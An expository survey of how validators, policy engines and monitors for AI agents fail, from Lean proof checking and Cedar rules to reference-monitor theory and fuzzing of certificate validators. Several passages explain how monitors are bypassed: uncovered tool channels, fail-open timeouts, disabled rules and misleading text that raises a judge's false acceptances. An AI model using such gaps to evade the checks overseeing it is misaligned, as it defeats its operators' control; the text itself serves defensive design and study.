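# How validators, policy engines and monitors fail, and how much assurance they need

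## What a checker's verdict depends on

A checker is any automatic mechanism whose verdict others rely on. Compilers, virus scanners and access-control systems have contained checkers for decades. AI developers also need them because AI systems produce proofs, programs and actions faster than people can review them. A program does the reviewing instead, and people act on its verdict.

A validator is a checker that accepts or rejects a finished artefact, such as a file, proof, program or answer. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs, has a validator called the kernel, a small core program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Mathematicians who receive a proof from an AI system can therefore run the kernel before reading the proof. They need more than the everyday check, though. The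 Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like malicious code, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user.

A policy engine applies written rules to determine whether a proposed action may go ahead. AI agents, models that act through software tools, send their requests to such engines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened one to all customers in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before allowing or denying access.

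A monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm or stops the system. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers that look for dangerous content in conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, then passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

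### The verdict and the claim

A checker's verdict means only that this input passed these rules. People use it to support much broader claims, such as "the agent cannot delete customer records".

Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean's kernel can accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody intended. Similarly, the security documentation for Cedar, the open-source language in which AWS customers write their access rules, makes Cedar's developers responsible for evaluating rules correctly and users responsible for writing rules that express what they want.

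Rules that judge each action correctly on its own may still miss a harmful combination. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that retrieves a sensitive document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outsider. Each action is permissible alone, so an engine that checks requests one at a time correctly approves each one but doesn't prevent the leak. Tallam considers this a structural limit of existing policy engines, but at least one product is now an exception. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that take account of earlier actions in the same session, although someone still has to foresee the combination and write the rule.

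Suppose the rules are right. Five conditions then have to hold before the verdict supports the claim:

1. The right version of the checker examined the right version of the object.
2. The checker received all the information that its rules refer to.
3. The checker ran in the configuration that its owner intended.
4. Every relevant action had to cross an enforcement point, the place in a system where a verdict can actually stop an action.
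5. The checker reliably reported its own failures.

### One approved deletion

For example, a company might keep customer records and temporary exports in one data store. A housekeeping agent may delete the exports but must never delete a customer record. The company writes two rules in Cedar. One permits the agent to delete records from the store, and the other forbids deleting any record in the category "customer". A gateway looks up the record's category in a catalogue, sends the request to the policy engine, carries out the decision and writes a log. Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies. If none applies, it approves the request if any "permit" rule applies, and otherwise denies it.

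If the agent asks to delete a batch of stored records and the log entry reads "approved", an auditor may conclude that no customer record was lost. That inference is fair when all five conditions hold, but any one of them can fail without changing the log entry.

Both the rules and the content being checked can change. If the company added the "forbid" rule just before the request, the engine may have applied the old rules, because changes take a few seconds to reach the evaluation path, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. Or the engine may have approved a list of exports, and another process added customer records to it before the deletion ran. A hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do) can tie the verdict to the exact contents checked. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes this for tools, with a gateway that records a hash of each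 tool's description at approval. A log should also record which checker ran. As of February 2026, Axiom Math's *comparator*, a proof-checking service, supported only Lean 4.21.0 and ignored the version that callers named. The more likely harm is that it would reject good proofs written for other versions, but a caller who requested another version and logged that request would also have recorded the wrong version.

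Incomplete input is harder to notice. Suppose the catalogue has no category for some of the records. The "forbid" rule needs that field, so evaluating it causes an error, and Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. The "permit" rule still applies, so Cedar approves the request and reports the error only in the diagnostics that accompany its answer. Cedar's remedy is a schema, which declares the fields that each kind of request and record contains. Rules that pass validation against the schema produce no such errors, provided that the actual requests and records also conform to it.

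The same weakness appears wherever a check reads less than its rules need. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) requires the gateway to work out the operation, the resource and every field that the policy governs, because a tool's name alone gives too little information. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged a user's messages and the model's replies separately. When Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that read each reply alongside the message that prompted it, human testers' successful attacks fell by more than half, though the new classifier needed 50% more computing.

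Configuration mistakes can also disable a rule without anyone noticing. AWS lets customers try out a single rule in a log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates the rule and reports the result but leaves it out of the decision. If someone put the "forbid" rule into that mode for a trial and forgot it, only the "permit" rule would count and the log would read "approved". A separate switch puts the whole engine into log-only mode. The gateway then ignores every decision, so the log may even record a denial while the deletion goes ahead. Both switches enforce by default, so this failure occurs only if someone changes a setting. A spelling mistake can also disable a rule. Cedar's guide to policy validation explains that a rule about a "Uzer" is well formed but matches no "User" and has no effect. People complain when a misspelt "permit" rule blocks legitimate work, but not when a misspelt "forbid"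 rule fails to block a request. The company can detect both the forgotten trial and the misspelling with a known-bad test, in which it submits a request that the engine must refuse, here the deletion of a dummy customer record, and confirms the refusal.

The approval can also be correct but fail to prevent harm because the harmful action never reaches the checker. Suppose the batch held only exports, but the agent's host also offers a built-in command-line tool with access to the store, and the agent uses it to delete customer records. The gateway's log shows only one approved deletion of exports. *Coverage*, the share of relevant objects or actions that reach the checker, is below 100% here. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that where a control works by wrapping each tool in a check, one forgotten wrapper lets the action run silently. It adds that every reference monitor, the classical name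 for a check that all access must pass through, depends on its placement in this way.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway on a separate machine from the agent, ranks three remedies by strength. The weakest is to scan configuration files for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one is to place the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't get them. *Mandato* (2026) blocks bypass at the tool servers, which accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. Without a barrier of this kind, an empty log is weak evidence that nothing happened. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) advises operators to treat uncovered channels as unknown, and to draw conclusions from missing records only where all traffic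 must pass through the gateway.

Lastly, an action may go through without the policy engine having decided anything. Suppose the engine times out, and a programmer wrote the gateway to treat a timeout as approval so that the housekeeping job would keep running. This system is *fail-open*, meaning that the action goes through when the checker breaks or times out, whereas a *fail-closed* system blocks it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the fail-closed principle to records, so its gateway denies an action if it cannot reach the store that holds the evidence.

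Cedar's designers considered failing closed, by denying every request whenever a rule produced an error. They chose to skip broken rules instead, because an application that ran well with 100 rules could stop altogether when someone added a faulty 101st. An application can still read the diagnostics and refuse the request itself. That seems the better choice for deletions, since the company can repeat a delayed clean-up but may not be able to restore a customer's file. Whichever way the system fails, the log needs a separate entry for "no decision", and the outcome has to appear where the calling program looks for it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, when a request is blocked and the developer has not configured a fallback model, the response has a stop reason and status code 200, the web's ordinary code for success. A program that reads only the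 status code would count the block as a completed answer.

### Errors and the trusted base

A *false acceptance* occurs when the checker passes something it should have stopped. Its rate, β, is the share of bad inputs that pass. A *false rejection* occurs when the checker stops something it should have passed. Its rate, α, is the share of good inputs that are stopped.

Much of the literature calls one of these two errors a "false positive", but which one depends on the field. In research on AI graders, a positive is an answer marked correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that passed, while in monitoring a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a harmless event that set one off. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a "false positive rate" of 1.2% for a gateway tested on 500 harmless tool calls. This figure is α, because the gateway stopped six calls it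 should have passed. A reader used to papers on graders would take it for β and conclude that 1.2% of bad actions get through.

Many checkers compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. AWS warns that a threshold set too low blocks legitimate requests and one set too high may let threats pass. Neither error rate accounts for actions that never reach the checker. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that reach the checker and β the share of those that it misses. If nothing else stops harmful actions, the share that gets through is 1 − *c*(1 − β). With *c* at 90% and β at 1%, that share is about 11%, and a perfect checker would only reduce it to 10%.

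The cause of a false acceptance matters as well as the rate. A *soundness bug* is a fault that makes a checker accept something its own rules forbid, but a false acceptance can also come from rules that forbid too little. Some errors occur at random, while an *exploitable error* is one that the checked system can learn to trigger. If errors are exploitable, a β measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often a persistent agent will get past the checker.

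A checker's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for its verdict to be right, including the parser, compiler, configuration and hardware. For the deletion request, it includes the catalogue and the gateway as well as the policy engine. The strictest procedure in Lean's manual builds the suspect proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and then checks the exported result outside it, optionally with a second, independently written checker. Even then, according to the manual, the user must trust Lean's logic, the comparison tool, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement to be proved, and must trust that the checkers used don't all share a bug.

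Cedar's developers shrink their trusted base by *differential testing*, which means giving the same input to several checkers and investigating every disagreement. They have proved properties of a formal model written in Lean, and they compare the production engine with that model. This catches faults in the engine but doesn't check whether the company's catalogue is complete.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

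A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but it can't show that a given installation meets them. It also helps to check how much an author has proved. Tallam, for example, states that his architecture's guarantees rest on structural argument, not formal proof.

In an experiment the researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can calculate both error rates, but those rates depend on which cases they chose. The gateway that Nian and colleagues describe also blocked all 48 attacks in its test set. Even if those attacks had been a random sample of real ones, no misses in 48 would still be compatible with a β of about 6%. The set was curated, so even that estimate may not apply to real attacks.

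Measurements of deployed controls use real traffic and configurations, but usually lack labels showing which verdicts were correct. AWS suggests that customers without labelled data sample requests from the high, low and middle ranges of a classifier's scores and judge them by hand. Scans of code give less direct evidence about outcomes. Nian and colleagues cite 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, which they call security measurements. Such a finding shows that the code has a weakness, but not that any agent has acted on it.

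An incident report proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and a good one identifies which condition failed. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests went well. Incidents are also reported only if somebody notices them. The company with the "approved" entry in its log would have had nothing to report until a customer asked for a record that no longer existed.

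## What theory says a checker can guarantee

Most of the conditions behind that log entry date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual protection was to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear every user for its most secret contents. This protection no longer worked once a malicious user could have a legitimate account and write programs on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the alternative proposed by a panel of specialists.

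### The reference monitor

The panel built its proposal on the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

1. Every access must go through it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

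If some accesses bypass the mechanism, harm can occur even when all its decisions are right, as when the housekeeping agent deleted customer records through a command-line tool. Anderson added that any programs that have to skip the check become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamperproof and small. A backup tool with unrestricted access to the data store would be one such program.

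An agent that can tamper with the mechanism can approve its own requests, for instance by editing the rule file. If the mechanism is too large to analyse, nobody can establish that it always decides correctly, or even that every access reaches it. Hiring a team to attack the system can't establish this either, because a team that fails might have missed a flaw. According to Anderson, every known team had succeeded in breaking in.

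The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor. The supervisor acted for the user with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson thought that a similar Honeywell machine could still run a secure query service if users could only submit queries and the query program checked every reference to the data. Even then, somebody might have planted a hidden entrance in the software underneath.

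Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the first requirement *complete mediation*. They extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and said it needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions, because those decisions must be updated whenever someone's permissions change. They argued for small mechanisms because people rarely attempt improper access in normal use, so a mistake that opens an unwanted path can go unnoticed until someone inspects the code.

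Specialists have accepted these ideas more readily than industry has applied them. In *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, Irvine recalls a 1997 debate that the concept's defenders won by a large margin at a leading security conference. Irvine blames the concept's limited use on customers who didn't demand security and managers who wouldn't pay for it. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that some of the principles had become staples of security practice but that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

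### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The owner of a reference monitor chooses its rules, but no monitor can enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor's decisions can depend only on what the program has done so far in this run, not on the program's future steps or on what it would have done in other circumstances.

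Schneider showed that any rule such a monitor enforces must have three features. Write *p*(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule".

- The rule judges each run separately. A program obeys the rule if *p*(σ) is true for every run σ that the program can produce.
- Later steps can't repair a violation. If *p*(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then *p* is false for every continuation of τ.
- Every violation appears after finitely many steps. If *p*(σ) is false, then *p* is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

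Rules with all three features are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. An example is Schneider's rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Suppose a program attempts this sequence:

Send → FileRead → Compute → Send

The monitor allows the first message. When the program reads the file, the monitor changes state. It then allows the computation and halts the program before the second message.

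This rule would prevent the leak in Tallam's example of the summarised document, but it would also block every harmless message sent after any file was read. A more precise rule would forbid only messages that reveal something about the document, but no halting monitor can enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on whether a different secret would have changed the message, and a single run can't show this. In practice, people enforce a stricter safety property and accept the false rejections.

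A monitor that can only halt a program also can't enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. After a customer pays, it can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. It can never establish that the promise has been broken either, since delivery might still come. Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property. The monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, but not one measured in seconds, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock.

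Monitors with more ways to intervene can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. It required a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by blocking every action.

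For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding each payment back:

| The program attempts | The edit automaton lets out |
|---|---|
| pay | nothing yet |
| confirm | pay, then confirm |
| pay | nothing yet |
| (the program ends) | nothing, so the second payment never happens |

A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. If it lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it halts the program first, it may stop a run that would have obeyed the rule. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata, which can also suppress and insert actions, can enforce safety properties, some liveness properties (which require something good to happen eventually), and some properties that are neither.

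### Irreversible actions by AI agents

An edit automaton can hold an action back only if the program can continue without it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, studied the harder case of a policy engine that must decide on an AI agent's tool call before it has an irreversible effect. Even with perfect information about each action, such an engine can enforce only safety properties, and it needs enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable. It can enforce a daily limit on transfers but not the payment rule. Letting the engine replace a proposed action with another doesn't let it enforce any more rules.

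Ray also found that no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up. A program can determine this for a simpler language that still covers spending caps and revoked permissions. Designers of rule languages therefore have to trade expressiveness against the ability to detect a rule that has no effect.

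In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the power of edit automata by delaying some of the monitor's decisions. They ran an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine and applied doubtful file changes to a copy that only the agent could see. Their monitor also held back outgoing requests when the agent could continue with a stand-in reply, but it had to decide immediately when the agent needed the real one. The delay helps because the purpose of a change that looks like ordinary setup may become clear only when it runs.

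On AgentDojo, a set of tasks on which attackers try to hijack tool-using agents, the system cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 82.7% without the system. A stricter version, which refused everything the written policy couldn't approve, stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, so waiting let the agent do more legitimate work. The theory guarantees that no held effect gets out before the monitor releases it, but not that the monitor releases the right ones. By default, a language model decided which effects to release, and it could be wrong.

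### Rules that need a judgement

A policy engine can add up transfers exactly, but it can only estimate whether an email contains personal information. When it has to estimate, the best it can do is keep one error rate within a limit and minimize the other. Ray applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result that gives the optimal test for a fixed tolerated rate of false acceptance, β.

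For each observation *x*, such as a classifier's score, the test computes the likelihood ratio:

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* if the action breaks the rule) / P(*x* if the action obeys it)

The likelihood-ratio test blocks actions with a high ratio and sets the threshold so that the rate of false acceptance, β, equals the tolerated rate. No other test that uses the same information has a lower rate of false rejection, α, at that β.

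Suppose a classifier gives only three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Actions that break the rule | Actions that obey it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |

If the owner tolerates a β of 30%, the best test blocks only high-scoring actions, and α is 5%. At a β of 5%, it must also block medium-scoring actions, which raises α to 20%. At a β of 1%, it must also block a random four-fifths of low-scoring actions, and α rises to 84%. Combining the scores more cleverly can't improve on these figures, so a better checker would need better information about each action.

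Estimating β reliably also takes data. Ray tested 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were attacks, and set each judge's threshold by a method that guarantees an average β below a chosen limit. With the limit at 5%, every judge had to block everything. Each calibration used only 17 or 18 attacks, which by the method's usual formula is too few to guarantee 5% for any judge that lets something through, so the result is weak evidence about the judges. With the limit at 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

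Even a low β adds up over many attempts. If an agent makes *H* attempts to break a rule and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a β of 1% and 50 attempts, this chance is about 39%. An exploitable error is worse, because the agent can repeat whatever worked. Ray added short misleading text to what the judges read, without changing the underlying instruction. At a fixed threshold, β rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test.

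Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray described two systems with identical error rates and identical behaviour when nothing is blocked. After a block, one stops and the other attempts a new violation. Evaluators can't tell them apart using recorded traffic from an unguarded agent, so they have to run the agent with the checker in place. When Ray did this on 389 tasks, one checker prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. A second checker prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the new successes to the checkers' influence on the agent, though some may reflect chance variation between runs.

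### The object judged must be the object used

All these results assume that the action carried out is the one the checker judged. In practice, time passes between the check and the action, and if anything the verdict depended on changes in that time, the verdict no longer applies.

A cryptographic digest closes this gap for an artefact with fixed contents, such as a file, a proof or a program. A digest is a hash designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different contents with the same value. The checker computes the digest of the exact contents it approves. The program that uses the artefact recomputes the digest and stops if the two differ. It must then use the same copy whose digest it computed, because fetching the artefact again would reopen the gap.

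Digests work less well for data that keeps changing. In the deletion example, a digest could prove that the list of record numbers was the same at approval and at deletion. But if an employee reclassified one of those records from "export" to "customer" in between, the list would still match and the agent would delete a customer record. A digest of the whole catalogue would reveal changes made before the comparison, but not a change made between the comparison and the deletion.

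The remedy is to make the check and the action indivisible. The database can lock the records until both are complete. Alternatively, the deletion request can include the version number that the checker read, and the database can, in a single step, confirm that the number is still current and delete the record. Both methods need support from the system that holds the data, which a company can arrange for its own database but usually not for an outside service.

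Web requests have a similar gap. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may test only one client's websites. The agent requests an approved address, and the site redirects it to an address outside the client's domain. The paper's monitor treats the redirected request as a new action and refuses it. If the monitor checked only the original request, the agent's software could follow the redirect to an address the monitor had never checked.

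### Small checkers for untrusted answers

A checker can be much simpler than the program whose work it checks. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the result. That confirmation is just as reliable if the program that found the factors is badly written or even malicious.

Proof assistants, programs that help people write and check formal proofs, use the same division of labour. The *de Bruijn criterion* requires a proof assistant to produce a complete proof that a small, independent program can check. The search for the proof may involve millions of lines of code or an AI model, but only the small program belongs to the trusted base. Lean's kernel is one such program, and it has had bugs too, despite its small size.

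Schneider describes the same arrangement for software, called *proof-carrying code*. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's security rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so nobody has to trust the supplier or monitor the program for violations of that rule.

This method depends on the answer having a certificate that a short program can check. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why some claims are easier to certify than others. The claim "this statement has a proof" has the form "some *w* passes the check", which logicians call Σ1, so one valid proof is enough to establish it. The claim "this program has no exploit" has the form "every *w* fails the check", which is Π1. A finite list of failed attacks can't establish it, because the next attack might succeed.

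Kang and Kim also prove that a better search program can't remove this difference. Consider a program that proposes candidates, checks each one and answers "no" when its budget runs out. Its "yes" is always right, but if no algorithm can decide the question in general, its "no" is wrong in infinitely many cases, however good its proposals are. An AI system that searches for weaknesses and finds none therefore gives much weaker evidence than one that finds a weakness. Establishing that there are none requires a proof, which a small checker can then check.

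Many answers people want from AI systems have no such certificate. A short program can't confirm that a summary is fair or that a forecast gives the right probability, because that depends on human judgement or facts about the world.

### Who checks the checker?

Even a small checker depends on the compiler that translates its source code into machine code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could be altered to insert a hidden weakness into another program, and to insert the same alteration into each new version of itself that it compiles. The source code of both programs would look clean, and recompiling them with the altered compiler would not remove the weakness. Someone could therefore read every line of a proof checker's source and still run a checker that accepts false proofs. The tools that built the compiler, and the hardware,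 could undermine the checker too.

Anderson's report had raised the issue 12 years earlier and recommended either certifying that compilers contained no hidden entrances or checking their output independently. The second option applies the de Bruijn idea to compilers, since it requires trust in whatever checks the output instead of in the compiler.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. If a checker relies on an inconsistent theory, it can follow its rules perfectly and still accept falsehoods, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A proof of consistency from within the theory would offer little assurance, since one could be derived in an inconsistent theory too. The theorem still allows a proof that a checker's code follows its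 rules, but not a proof, inside the theory, that those rules never lead to a contradiction.

Neither problem has a complete solution, but engineers and logicians can reduce the remaining doubt. One way is to prove the checker's logic consistent in another system. In 2006 John Harrison did this for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, by adding a stronger axiom about infinite sets. Anyone who relies on his proof has to trust that axiom.

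Another approach is to use independent implementations. David Wheeler applied this idea to Thompson's problem with *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the source is genuine and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. A hidden addition would prevent the match unless the unrelated compiler contained a corresponding one.

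Independence is hard to establish, however. Suppose two checkers each have a β of 5% and the system blocks whatever either one rejects. Their combined β is 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still 5% if both miss the same cases, which can happen when their developers worked from the same mistaken specification. The combined α is at least the larger of the two separate rates and can be as high as their sum.

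A small trusted base helps because it leaves less code to inspect, rewrite independently or prove correct. It doesn't help if developers shrink the checker by moving difficult work into a parser or catalogue that the verdict still depends on.

### From the model to the deployed system

A theorem about a checker is a theorem about a mathematical model of it. Anderson's panel therefore asked for two kinds of certification: a proof that the model was secure, and a demonstration that each system built from it matched the model. Even then, the panel assumed that the system identified its users correctly, its hardware worked, and guards and locks protected the equipment.

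Recent work on agents keeps the same separation. David and colleagues proved that their monitor keeps an agent within a written contract, which sets the permitted targets, actions, budgets and recipients of information. The proof holds however the agent behaves, even if an attacker controls it, and Lean has checked the proof's formal core. But the proof assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect, and that the record the monitor receives describes the action correctly. Lean can't check whether a particular installation meets these assumptions. Hempel and colleagues likewise assume that their monitor covers every channel out of the virtual machine, and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly.

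Schneider's rule about files and messages shows how hard it can be to make such an assumption true. The rule is easy to state and the two-state monitor is easy to verify. But a real program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and the model's "Send" has to include them all. If the developers overlook one, the proof remains valid but forbidden messages can still get out. Developers can extend a proof to cover more of the code, but the proof still relies on a description of whatever lies outside that code, and researchers have found bugs in verified software at such boundaries.

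A monitor's position can also leave it unable to enforce a policy. In an example from David and colleagues, a contract allows an agent to read web pages but not to submit data to them. A monitor in the operating system can identify the destination of each connection, but encryption hides whether the agent is reading or submitting. The monitor would therefore have to block every connection or let forbidden submissions through. To enforce the contract, it has to inspect each request before the agent's software encrypts it. A known-bad test, in this case a forbidden submission to a dummy site, can reveal a monitor installed in the wrong place.

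## Experiments that test validators with cases of known answer

A proof about a checker doesn't show that the running program matches the proof's model. Testers can check the running program directly by giving it inputs whose correct verdict they already know and looking for wrong answers. When a computer generates the inputs at random, often by the million, this is called *fuzzing*. It suits validators because they judge finished artefacts, so testers don't have to simulate a whole deployment.

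### How such a test works

Testers first need inputs. Random bytes rarely work, because the validator's parser rejects nearly all of them before the more interesting rules run. Testers therefore write a generator that follows the format's grammar, or take real artefacts apart and recombine the pieces. They also need a way to get the right verdict for each input without working it out by hand, a difficulty researchers call the *oracle problem*. They then run the validator and record its acceptances, rejections, crashes and timeouts. During triage, the final step, they group the suspicious verdicts, shrink each input to the smallest one that still causes the trouble, and trace it to a fault that the developers can confirm.

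The oracle problem is usually the hard part. Donaldson (2026) spent twelve years mainly on *formal methods*, which use mathematics to establish that software is correct, before turning to fuzzing. He sees the oracle problem as the link between the two fields, since solving it takes the same reasoning about what a program means. Testers have four main solutions:

| Method | Why the tester knows the right verdict | What can go unnoticed |
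|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | Several checkers apply the same rules, so they should agree | A mistake that all of them share |
| Verdict-preserving transformation | The change to the input can't affect the right verdict | A verdict that is wrong both before and after the change |
| Deliberately invalid input | The tester builds in a contradiction | False rejections, and rules that the contradiction doesn't touch |
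| Planted fault (a *mutant*) | The tester inserted the error | Real mistakes that don't resemble the planted ones |

Donaldson gives an example of a transformation for testing solvers, programs that determine whether a formula can be true. The tester takes two formulas that each have a solution and share no variables, then joins them with a new variable defined as the sum of one variable from each. The combined formula looks quite different but must still have a solution, so the tester knows the correct answer without solving anything. If a solver reports that the combined formula has no solution, the solver has a fault.

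Mutants can also test the rules that a checker applies. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, proposed altering a program while leaving its formal specification unchanged. Suppose the correct answer is 5, but the specification requires only that a function return a positive number. A mutant that returns 6 would still pass, which shows that the specification is too weak. But some alterations don't change a program's behaviour, so a person has to look at each mutant that passes.

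Running a program can also expose errors in a tool that analyses it. In *Checkification*, Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues (2025) turned the properties that an analyser had inferred about a program into checks inside that program, then ran it on random test cases. If a check fails, either the inferred property was false or the check itself has a bug. The method revealed many bugs in CiaoPP, an analyser with over half a million lines of code, but it can refute only the properties that the test cases exercise.

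When a validator disagrees with the reference it is tested against, either may be wrong. Donaldson's group wrote a formal model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a standard format for programs that run on graphics processors, and compared it with the written standard, the test suites and the official validator. The group found mistakes in all four, including its own model. It eventually restated the rules more simply, and the standard now contains the new version.

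### Certificate validators

When a browser opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain site. The browser's library for TLS, the protocol that secures the connection, must confirm that a chain of authorities vouches for the certificate, that each authority was entitled to do so, and that the connection falls within the certificate's valid dates and permitted uses.

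For *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet. They recombined the parts into 8,127,600 "frankencerts", which all had the correct format but often broke the rules about what a certificate may contain. According to slides for the paper, the existing test collections of six libraries held between 9 and 54 certificates each, most of them merely well formed.

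The researchers ran eight libraries on the frankencerts and grouped the certificates by the pattern of verdicts. They found 208 distinct discrepancies, which they traced to 15 root causes. Some were harmless, because the standard leaves certain choices open. Many were serious false acceptances, which typically occurred because a library didn't check what an authority or a key was allowed to do. Three libraries, for instance, ignored the field that specifies a key's purpose, so anyone who stole a company's software-signing key could have impersonated its web servers.

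One fault in the GnuTLS library came from a mismatch between two settings. The library was supposed to trust old-format authorities only if the user's machine listed them, but it trusted any of them. None of the 243,246 real certificates triggered this fault, so a β measured on ordinary certificates would not have reflected it, even though an attacker could have made a certificate that triggered it.

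Brubaker and colleagues also found rejections that gave the wrong reason. If a certificate had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer, one library reported only the expiry, and two browsers passed on that message. People often click through expiry warnings, so a correct rejection could still end in an insecure connection. Others had discovered a separate fault that made GnuTLS fail open by treating certain parsing errors as successful validation.

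Differential testing can't reveal a mistake that every library shares, and independent programmers repeat each other's mistakes. For example, a missing check on who may act as an authority became known in Microsoft's software in 2002 and was later found in Apple's iOS.

### Program analysers

A program analyser examines code and reports whether something bad, such as a crash, can happen when it runs. An early fuzzing test of such a tool used Csmith, a generator of random C programs built for testing compilers. According to Donaldson, the test led to fifty bugs being found and fixed in Frama-C, an analysis platform for C. Frama-C also exposed faults in Csmith, which shows that the tester's "known" answer can be wrong too. Some of the generated programs had no defined meaning under the C standard, although Csmith was designed to avoid them.

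Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, compared six analysers. They started with 1,393 C programs from the benchmark collection of a verification competition and replaced the existing assertions with new ones, each claiming that some expression never equals some number. This gave 25,960 variants, and each analyser had 30 seconds to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".

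Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so the researchers compared the analysers' results. If most reported "unsafe" and one reported "safe", they suspected that the "safe" result was a false acceptance. They also gave special weight to CBMC, an analyser that reports a violation only when it has found an execution that leads to it. In one case the majority was wrong, because three analysers handled individual bits too imprecisely and only the fourth gave the right answer. There were no false alarms in the results when at least four analysers, or CBMC, disagreed with the suspected one.

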